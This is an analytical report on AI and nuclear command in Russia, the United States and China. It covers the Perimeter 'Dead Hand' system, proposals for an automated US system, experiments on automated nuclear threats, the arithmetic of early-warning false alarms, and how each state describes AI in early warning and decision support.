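Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", is a backup command system for Russia's nuclear forces. Soviet engineers designed it so that the country could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders and cut their links to the missiles. The better sources describe a small crew of officers who receive the power to launch, but leave it unclear how much choice those officers have. Some press reports instead describe a machine that would fire on its own.

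*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes Kazbek, the system separate from Perimeter that normally carries launch orders. The president, the defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcase". The rocket forces' command posts need codes from at least two of the three for permission to fire. A strike that killed all three would leave the missiles without a valid order. Strategists call this decapitation, and Soviet leaders feared it. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2019 that they had believed American intermediate-range missiles near their borders could carry out such a strike.

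### From activation to launch

David Hoffman, an American journalist, described the system in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes, and in a 2015 podcast, which The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* draws on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add details about the sensors. Together with Ryabikhin's paper, these accounts give the following sequence:

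1. Leaders who fear that a nuclear attack is under way switch the system on. Hoffman calls this the "permission sanction". It gives a duty crew authority to fire if the remaining conditions come true.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link is dead, it treats the leaders as lost.
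4. Officers in a deep, spherical concrete bunker watch three lights, one each for the permission, the loss of the leadership and the nuclear strike. If all three come on, they can launch the command rockets.
5. The command rockets carry radio transmitters. As they fly, they broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles in silos and, according to Ryabikhin, on submarines.

All three conditions must hold at once, so a false alarm from a satellite would not be enough to trigger a launch. The system could also make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubts a warning can switch Perimeter on and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on giving an order within minutes. But the conditions could be met by coincidence. If a single nuclear weapon exploded on Russian soil while a cyberattack or a conventional strike had cut communications, the lights might come on even though the leaders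 were alive and wanted to hold fire.

### Does the crew decide?

In the passage that Warrior Maven quotes, Hoffman writes that the officers "could launch" the rockets, while Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, writes that three officers "were to launch" them. Hoffman's wording, if exact, means that someone in the bunker makes a final judgement and might refuse, whereas Field's would mean that the crew has standing orders to launch and resembles the officer in the previous section who presses "confirm". Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who once served in the Soviet air force, writes that Perimeter's characteristics are unknown and that most of what is said about it is rumour from Western media.

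Claims that Perimeter is fully automatic have weaker support. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) cites reports of a system that "would automatically trigger" missile launches after an attack. But according to The War Zone, the Soviets reportedly considered a fully automatic design and rejected it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system the Soviets built "semi-autonomous".

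Some of the confusion may come from the final stage, which could run without people. In The War Zone's account, the command rockets send launch codes to crews at the silos, who would still have to act. But Ryabikhin writes that Russia could launch even if the missile units' personnel were dead. If so, the officers in the bunker would be the last people involved.

The claim that Perimeter uses AI has even less support. Ryabikhin mentions "unconfirmed information" that its central component runs on AI software but does not vouch for it. Schwartz and Horowitz classify the system as hard-coded and rules-based. Both descriptions could be true, because fixed-rule programs count as AI under broad definitions such as CNA's. None of these accounts offers evidence that Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter.

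### What Russian officials have said

In the clearest official statement, General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin also cites the Defence Ministry's website, which dates the system's introduction to 1986, but The War Zone reports that the Soviets first put it into operation in 1984.

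Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel-general, gave a more recent account in a November 2018 interview. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a report by the Russian agency Interfax-AVN whose headline says that Perimeter "has been modernized". It is unclear what the modernisation involved. In the same interview, Yesin warned that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States deployed missiles in Europe. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) calls him a former commander of the rocket forces, but according to Interfax he ran their main staff from 1994 to 1996, more than two decades before the interview.

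Putin spoke about nuclear command at unusual length on 11 November 2020, at a meeting in Sochi with his defence minister and General Gerasimov. He said that Russia had improved its fixed and mobile command posts and expanded their "analytical and operational capabilities", including monitoring and analysis of the situation. He also said that every post could now receive full updates in real time and that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly complete. He asked officials to keep upgrading the whole system so that it would work "even in the event of a nuclear strike".

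Putin mentions neither Perimeter nor AI in the passages that The War Zone and The Moscow Times quote. Either AI or ordinary software could do the analysis he described. He also said that the equipment remained "as simple and reliable as a Kalashnikov rifle". This suggests a preference for technology that engineers fully understand, a description that fits neural networks poorly.

The new facility also suggests that Russia wants people to stay in command during a nuclear war. An expert named Mikhailov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the facility would need room for several thousand people and would keep control of Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers after a strike (the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Orders a New Nuclear-Proof Command Center*). If the facility works, Russia is less likely to need Perimeter.

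These statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the system, including who may activate it, whether leaders can switch it off again, and whether the officers may refuse to fire. A crew free to refuse would clearly meet Russia's 2026 promise of "decisive human involvement" in nuclear matters, but a crew that must fire might also meet it if Moscow counts the leader's advance permission as the decisive act.

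### Why say so little?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, first made details public in 1993. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and keeps that secret from the Americans too. Strangelove, the US President's science adviser, points out that this defeats the purpose, because a device can't deter people who have never heard of it.

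Russia now admits that Perimeter exists but explains little about it, which arguably helps deterrence. An enemy who knows the system exists can't count on escaping retaliation by killing Russia's leaders, and can't easily plan to disable it without knowing how it works. Schwartz and Horowitz compare deliberate vagueness about automation with Washington's refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan. Such vagueness creates some fear while doing less political damage than announcing that a computer might start a nuclear war. They argue that even a modest chance that the system is real and active could influence an adversary.

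The argument also fits the value Russian doctrine places on uncertainty, but is still an inference about motive. Governments rarely publish how their nuclear command works, so Russian officials may be keeping quiet about Perimeter out of ordinary secrecy.

Vagueness about Perimeter harms both sides. American planners who don't know what its sensors measure can't tell whether a conventional attack on Russian communications would bring the system closer to firing. Exaggerated stories about Perimeter may also encourage other countries to copy it.

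### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin start with the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach command centres before anyone detected them.

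They consider three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept the deaths that strike caused. It could attack pre-emptively when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to launch, an option they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate.

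Their fourth option is an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin's design would be much more dangerous than Perimeter as Hoffman describes it. Perimeter leaves the launch decision to human officers, and only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of incoming weapons. This would automate launch on warning, so a false alarm could start a war even while the president was alive and reachable.

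They caution that AI is "no panacea" and cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shortage of time rather than any one remedy.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that leaders' shortage of time to respond is new. He writes that over long distances a hypersonic glide vehicle such as Russia's Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not the bomber base at Offutt in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

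He also doubts that the machine would have reliable data. Before a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks behind them. Unlike a Go program, which always has the exact position of every piece, an AI commander would have to act on incomplete and misleading reports. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore them, it might be no faster than a person.

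Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the survey study, raised further objections when Field interviewed him. He said engineers could train the system only on simulated attacks. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. Horowitz worried that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine, or that there might be "no Petrov" at all. He also argued that a country whose weapons can survive a first strike does not need to react so quickly.

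Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means the United States has already suffered a first one. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming warheads either. It can prevent a first strike only by deterring it, and submarines at sea already do that as long as someone can give them orders. To deal with the remaining problem, the loss of the leadership, O'Brien suggests cheaper options, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed instructions aboard each submarine, like the "Letter of Last Resort" that Britain already uses. Like Perimeter, such a letter lets a leader decide in advance, but it needs no AI.

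### Would an automated threat work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could make a nuclear threat more effective. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out invites destruction. A computer would carry it out regardless, unless programmed to take that consequence into account. A leader who hands over the decision therefore gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

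In one scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

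The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the ordinary one.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
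|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% for both | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

For the second public sample, the researchers removed the sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. MPs also read this version.

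The results only partly support the theory that people back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Only the first sample clearly showed both greater belief in the threat and greater readiness to back down. The second sample found the threat more believable but was not significantly readier to back down, and the MPs were readier to back down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. Even in the first sample, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Putin.

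Unlike Perimeter, the automated system in the scenario has no crew, responds to conventional weapons, and protects an invasion rather than Russia's ability to retaliate. Respondents also learned that the system was definitely on, so their answers are weak evidence of whether vagueness works.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would have to convince its enemies that its nuclear launch system was automated. It would be unlikely to show them the source code, which might reveal a weakness. It would also have a motive to bluff, since a false claim could bring the same advantage without the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO to rehearse its response to such threats, strengthen its second-strike forces, and avoid building an automated system of its own.

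## How does each state describe AI in early warning?

Specialists in all three countries want AI to help early warning systems tell leaders about an attack while the missiles are still in the air. Americans mostly talk about sorting data faster, so that the President has more time to decide. Chinese military authors write about AI and automation in warning alongside plans to fire back before the enemy's warheads land. Russian authors expect AI to estimate the size of an attack, the damage it will do and what the attacker intends.

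These descriptions differ in authority, and only the American ones come close to policy. The American descriptions come from a commander, a Pentagon office and a contractor, as well as outside analysts. The Chinese ones come mainly from engineering journals, and the Russian ones from a civilian scholar and a few officers and industry managers.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, the warning computer at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live system. The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, and fighters took off. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected an attack, and judged the alarm false within minutes.

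On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would not consist of only five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

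In 1979 the computer that combined the sensors' reports gave a false warning, although the reports themselves were correct. Officers could discover the error because they could still check each sensor separately. In 1983 the satellites gave a false warning, and Petrov had to judge it before radar could confirm or contradict it.

### How much does an alarm prove?

An example with invented numbers shows why a second source matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a satellite system detects 99.9 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, it would detect the one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. An officer who hears an alarm and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 1 percent.

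If a radar network with the same error rates is added, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, both systems would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. About ten real attacks would also occur in that time, so when both systems raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about ten in eleven, or 91 percent.

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 999, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 100 after the first alarm and about 10 to 1 after the second.

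If one AI model processes both the satellite and radar feeds, their errors may no longer be independent. In the worst case, the radar feed repeats every false alarm from the satellite feed, so the second alarm adds almost no information. The chance of an attack stays at about 1 percent, although the officer sees what looks like confirmation. If just one in a hundred of the satellite system's false alarms also appears in the radar feed, the chance of an attack after two alarms falls from 91 percent to 50 percent. If one in ten does, it falls to 9 percent.

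A crisis changes the starting probability, and with it the meaning of every alarm.

| Warning received | Calm: 1 in 100,000 a day | Tension: 1 in 1,000 a day | Severe crisis: 1 in 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 91% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, one false alarm in ten shared | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| Two alarms, all false alarms shared | 1% | 50% | 91% |

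In a severe crisis, one alarm is as convincing as two independent alarms in calm times, although the equipment is the same. No sensor measures how likely an attack was before the alarm, so leaders have to estimate this from what they think the enemy intends, and frightened leaders may estimate too high. If a leader believes the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, then after an alarm the leader will put the chance of attack at 91 percent when it is really 1 percent.

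False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because forces are moving and an enemy may be jamming or deceiving the sensors. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, the chance that a single alarm signaled a real attack would fall from 50 percent to 9 percent. Officers who still relied on the peacetime error rate would be far too confident that an attack was under way.

### The American case: faster processing and more time

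In a March 2025 statement to Congress, General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, made the official case for AI in general terms, writing that STRATCOM would use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists). He also wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems, which implies that much of the adoption still lay ahead. In the same passage he repeated the Biden administration's promise to keep a human in the loop, which covers at least the critical steps in warning.

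Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, explains how the speed might help. Satellites, radars and other intelligence sources collect more data than analysts can easily process in a crisis. A program that merged the data could give operators a clearer picture sooner. Agahi also describes three ways in which AI might reduce false alarms:

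- It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.
- It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.
- It could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

Comparing heat signatures might have helped in 1983, when reflected sunlight caused a false alarm, because sunlight looks different from a rocket plume. But the program would have needed examples of that unusual reflection, or some way to recognise that it had never seen one. It probably would not have helped in 1979, when the false alarm came from realistic test data. Such data are supposed to look like an attack, so a program that checked whether they resembled missiles might have made the alarm more convincing. Having a separate way to check the sensors did help in 1979.

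AI can save time only at some steps in early warning. It can sort satellite data faster, but commanders who insist on radar confirmation must still wait for a distant missile to rise above the radar's horizon. AI could remove that wait only by making them confident enough to act on the satellite report alone, without a second source. It is safer to save time on the surrounding steps, such as correlating reports and preparing the assessment for the President, though the extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning.

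The warning equipment in service is better documented than the plans. Agahi describes the current warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data and assessing the threat. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the press reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, planned a system to merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, and neither is evidence that machine learning already shapes the attack assessment a President would hear.

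Hays expects AI to combine data from satellites and from radars on land and at sea, shortening detection times and reducing false alarms. His forecast is mainly about missile defence, where the data guide an interceptor. Software that is good enough for missile defence may not be good enough for a decision to retaliate, because a mistaken nuclear launch could start a war, while a mistaken interception wastes an expensive missile and may alarm an adversary.

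The United States certifies equipment for nuclear command through a formal process meant to ensure that it will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The infrared warning satellites are certified. Hays warns that the Pentagon is adding many cheaper satellites, some linked to commercial systems, faster than officials can decide how to certify such networks. He asks how commanders should weigh lower-quality data from uncertified satellites, and how anyone could guarantee nuclear safety when AI helps merge the data. The certification rules are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether STRATCOM has answers to these questions.

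Software also cannot replace a missing sensor. The United States has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays says this left the country more exposed to missiles from the south, where weapons like the one China tested in 2021 could come from. Better analysis of satellite data might make officers more confident about what the satellites had detected, but it would not give them independent data from a second sensor.

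### China's early warning counterstrike

Under early warning counterstrike, China would retaliate after detecting an incoming nuclear attack but before the warheads exploded. A satellite would detect the launch and alert a command centre, radars would track the missiles, the leadership would decide, and crews would fire missiles kept ready in silos. The Pentagon treats it as equivalent to launch on warning.

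The posture would be a large change. The Princeton Program on Science and Global Security points out that China has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so retaliation could take hours or even days. That delay would also slow any retaliation based on a mistake. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) quotes the analyst Hans Kristensen's estimate that the new posture would leave "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact".

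Beijing does not officially acknowledge a posture of launching before impact, according to Cheng, so it has given no official account of AI's part in it. The State Council's 2015 military strategy white paper said China would improve strategic early warning to deter nuclear attack or threats, but it did not commit China to that posture.

The Academy of Military Science gave the clearest description in its 2013 textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. It wrote that China could launch after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us", and considered this compatible with no first use because the enemy would have fired first. Engineers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for China's land-based missile force, later called early warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defence. They argued that it would deter attack and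 let China respond without first absorbing a nuclear strike.

The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* no longer mentions early warning counterstrike, though it still calls for high alertness and rapid response. Cheng infers that China wants its forces to respond faster without committing itself to launch before an incoming strike lands. But she attributes both editions to the Academy of Military Science, when the PLA's National Defense University produced the 2020 one, so the omission may only reflect a difference between the two institutions' textbooks.

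China's early-warning hardware is more advanced than its official statements suggest. Cheng lists large radars at five sites, from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east, and three satellites that outsiders believe provide early warning, although China describes them as telecommunications satellites. The Heritage Foundation, summarising the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, adds two satellites launched in 2024 and early 2025. The Pentagon says China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. It also thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles that are very likely meant for this posture.

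Analysts disagree on how far China has moved from building these parts to operating them as one system. Cheng judges that China is "likely adopting" a launch-on-warning posture. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has warning sensors, missiles ready for quick launch and a command system fast enough for a basic version of launch on warning, but that the PLA "does not appear to have shifted its nuclear posture" yet. Satellite pictures of silos and radars can't show what orders the crews have.

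Chinese engineers want AI and automation to make warning quicker and more accurate. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a study by authors linked to the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, who tried to speed up and automate missile detection by combining data from many sensors. Other PLA-affiliated authors have used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile into one assessment. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and leave more time for a decision, almost the same argument that is made in the United States.

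Industry has made similar claims. Kania's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019) reports that at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Corporation displayed warning systems that would merge data from several sources. The company said its missile warning system would "support strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations". Kania cautions that little technical information is available beyond the advertising. None of this shows that the PLA has put machine learning into its operational warning network.

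Chinese authors pay more attention to the danger of missing an attack. Kania found that strategists worried about a stronger enemy destroying China's missiles before anyone noticed, and a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found a similar emphasis. This is reasonable for a country that had few missiles and weak sensors. But engineers who worry mainly about missed attacks will tend to make an alarm more sensitive, which is more dangerous when missiles can be launched within minutes.

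### What protects China against a false alarm?

Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, conclude that China "likely lacks" a rule like American dual phenomenology, under which two different kinds of sensor should agree. China now has infrared satellites and radars, so it could apply such a rule. They think China probably prefers technical fixes, because a procedural check would slow the response.

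Most strikingly, they report that the director of the Second Office of the Rocket Force Equipment Research Academy, a research body for China's missile force, won praise for eliminating security measures that had slowed command and control. If this is accurate, an official was rewarded for choosing speed over protection in the force that holds most of China's nuclear missiles.

Richter and Tom cite the US National Defense University, which published Logan and Saunders's study, rather than a Chinese document. They don't say who praised the director or which measures he removed. "Security measures" might mean checks against an unauthorised launch, or encryption or passwords that delayed routine messages. They don't say that he removed a check on whether an attack was real. The case is evidence that the Rocket Force values speed, but only weak evidence about its protection against false alarms.

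Their second argument is about data fusion, which reduces the effect of noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But the officer who receives a fused verdict may not be able to trace it to a particular satellite or radar. Richter and Tom warn that, under the pressure of an incoming strike, operators may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict without checking whether two separate systems agree.

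Multiplying the odds from two independent alarms, as in the example above, is a simple and valid form of fusion. China could limit the danger of a shared error by using a separate program for each type of sensor and treating the fused verdict only as advice. Richter and Tom say both practices would suggest a dual phenomenology rule, as would more discussion among China's leaders of false alarms. They found few such signs in Chinese journals.

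But a secret rule for operators would not normally appear in an engineering journal. Outsiders know the details of the American rule largely because the US government released a redacted instruction. The United States has kept the rule even though its engineers also work on fusing sensor data. Richter and Tom say that nobody can judge with high confidence whether China has such a rule. They show that Chinese authors seldom discuss one in public, which is a weaker finding than that China "likely lacks" one.

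Some Chinese military writers ask for protection against false alarms. In 2021 an expert writing in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated nuclear retaliation. A faulty chip at NORAD caused the 1980 alarm. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticising American policy, but Richter and Tom think he was also indirectly criticising China's. Neither writer was speaking for the government, and the 2021 warning about automated retaliation does not amount to a call for a second sensor to confirm an alarm.

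Engineers have proposed more specific protections. Researchers affiliated with the PLA and its Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Another group proposed checking several successive scans around an object's predicted position before declaring a detection. This would filter out brief flashes and random noise, but it would be less useful against a false source that persists and moves along the predicted path.

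With the invented numbers, if such fixes cut one system's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, a single alarm in calm times would mean a 9 percent chance of attack instead of 1 percent. To match two independent sensors, they would have to cut false alarms to one day in a million, or about one every 2,700 years. No country could confirm a rate that low from experience. It would have to rely on tests and simulations, which might leave out the conditions that cause the next false alarm.

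The 2013 textbook requires China to establish that the enemy has launched *nuclear* missiles, but radar and infrared sensors cannot tell what kind of warhead a missile carries. Even if two independent sensors correctly detected an incoming missile, China's leaders could still have to guess whether it was nuclear. A Chinese expert made this point about the American Tomahawk cruise missile in the newspaper *Global Times*, writing that it is virtually impossible to tell a conventional version from a nuclear one after launch.

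Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft are also harder to confirm than ballistic missiles, because they give off much less heat and do not follow a predictable arc. The PLA wants to detect them too, but Richter and Tom read this mainly as preparation for shooting them down. If they are right, a faint, uncertain cruise missile track would lead China to launch an interceptor rather than a nuclear weapon.

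### Russia: threat assessment and damage prediction

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a state institute in Moscow, gives the most direct Russian description. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he writes that "threat assessment and damage prediction" are the main tasks for AI in early warning. The software would estimate the scale of an attack, where it came from and what the attacker might intend, and would help leaders develop a response quickly. He is a civilian scholar, and his article is not a statement of Russian policy.

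Officers and managers who work with the warning system describe a narrower role for AI. The European Leadership Network's survey of Russian writing cites Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev, who argues that people can no longer process the volume of modern radar data and that neural networks should do it. Yury Anoshko, head of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations. But he insists that people must make the decisions based on warning data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences".

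Sergey Suchkov, head of Russia's Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, is the most authoritative of these sources. He said that when the system detected a North Korean launch in March 2022, the equipment worked automatically but his staff did the final analysis and confirmed the launch. His account is evidence of how the centre divides the work in practice. But it covers only one launch, which was not aimed at Russia, so it is weak evidence of how much checking the staff could do during an attack.

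Russia has clearly fielded a good deal of automation. The Don-2N radar, part of Moscow's missile defences, can track more than 100 ballistic targets automatically, although people must still press the button to fire interceptors. Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. But he uses a broad definition of AI from an encyclopaedia of the missile forces. It includes expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down, so his statement does not show that a neural network assesses attacks on Russia today.

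Software also cannot assess an attack from a direction that no sensor covers. Ryabikhin says Russia's warning network was in bad shape after the Soviet collapse, when several of its radars ended up outside Russian territory.

A program that predicted damage, rather than only detecting missiles, would have to estimate where the warheads were likely to land and which Russian forces and command posts might survive. A leader who learned that enough weapons would survive could wait, but one who expected to lose most of them would feel pressure to launch at once. An error in the forecast could therefore lead to a launch even if the sensors had correctly counted every missile.

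Intentions are harder still to verify, because no sensor can confirm a program's assessment of why someone launched a missile the way radar can confirm a satellite's detection of one. Agahi raises the same difficulty in the American case, writing that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

An estimate of intentions also affects the starting probability in the example above. Suppose a program treats an alarm as a sign of hostile intent and raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If officers then use the higher figure to interpret the same alarm, they will count the alarm twice and put the chance of an attack at 50 percent when the evidence supports 1 percent. To prevent this, officers would need to see the program's estimate from before the alarm and which data it had used.

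## How does each state describe AI in advising commanders and choosing targets?

Between a warning of attack and an order to launch, officers must work out what is happening, prepare options and match weapons to targets. American commanders speak openly about using AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. Chinese and Russian military writers discuss similar uses, mostly for conventional war. All three countries have made few official statements about AI in nuclear targeting. Most of the evidence concerns conventional weapons, or systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

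CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats AI in conventional systems as a separate source of nuclear risk, alongside AI in nuclear command and AI that shifts the balance between arsenals. A satellite program that the army bought to find tanks can also find a nuclear missile on a truck. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence work could give leaders "false confidence" in what they think they know.

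### Advice for American commanders

General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, gave one of the fuller American accounts of AI decision support. In his keynote at the 2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System Worldwide Conference in Omaha, he said his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex and urgent situations (Cotton, 2024). Two months earlier, according to The Washington Times (2024), he had told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data.

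Cotton did not describe any tools. In *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs*, 404 Media accused the Pentagon of relying on "vague buzzwords", which is a fair criticism where the tools are concerned. But he was specific about the obstacles. STRATCOM's data came in incompatible formats, new software waited a long time for permission to run on military networks, and staff still entered some data by hand. He said the command had "a long way to go" in making its data accessible. Given these problems, STRATCOM was probably not yet relying on an advanced AI adviser.

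The speech contained a request for research into the risks, including the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". For example, an intelligence office might use a language model to summarise reports of Russian troop movements. The summaries may reach the officers who brief the President, even though STRATCOM never bought the model and it is not part of any nuclear system. A safety rule that covered only nuclear software would not apply to the model.

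Cotton also said that superiority in AI would allow a "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which he presented as good for deterrence. Closer integration would also create more of these indirect routes into nuclear decisions, and might make it harder for an opponent to tell whether a conventional operation was preparation for a nuclear one.

Admiral Richard Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026). His public remarks on AI have been general. According to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, he said in his opening speech at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems, among other things, while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers. Salem does not quote him naming a particular project.

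Scharre and Depp (2026), two American analysts of military AI, think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI work. They say it is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office tasks, and that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that simpler AI is already used in areas such as early warning sensors, and that AI may also be used for decision support as confidence grows.

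Some decision support tools would influence a President more than others. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* notes that many options would stay open for only part of the short time a President has to decide. A program that showed which options were still available would save time without favouring any of them. Ranking the options would steer the choice, and leaving out "wait for more information" would steer it further, even though the President would still give the order.

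### Chinese writing on intelligentized command

The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. In the Chinese technical papers that Saalman surveyed, researchers from military academies, universities and the state electronics industry study machines that reason about cause and effect, methods for training one model across several sites, and small models that can run on weak computers near the front. They also discuss combining large and small models. For example, a small model aboard a drone might recognise a vehicle while a larger one at headquarters inferred what the enemy was doing.

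Much of this Chinese literature describes American advances. Saalman argues that it still influences Chinese research, because engineers may try to copy a foreign system or counter it. But a Chinese paper about an American command system is poor evidence that the PLA has built a similar one. These papers are also mostly about conventional war.

Contracts show more clearly what the PLA has bought. Its ground force awarded a contract to 4Paradigm, a Chinese company that advertises an automated machine learning platform for decision-making and modelling. A unit of the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space and cyber operations, ordered software to process text in several languages. The Rocket Force, which is separate from both, operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The purchases therefore show that Chinese commanders want software to help them analyse and decide, but they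 don't show that nuclear commanders have it.

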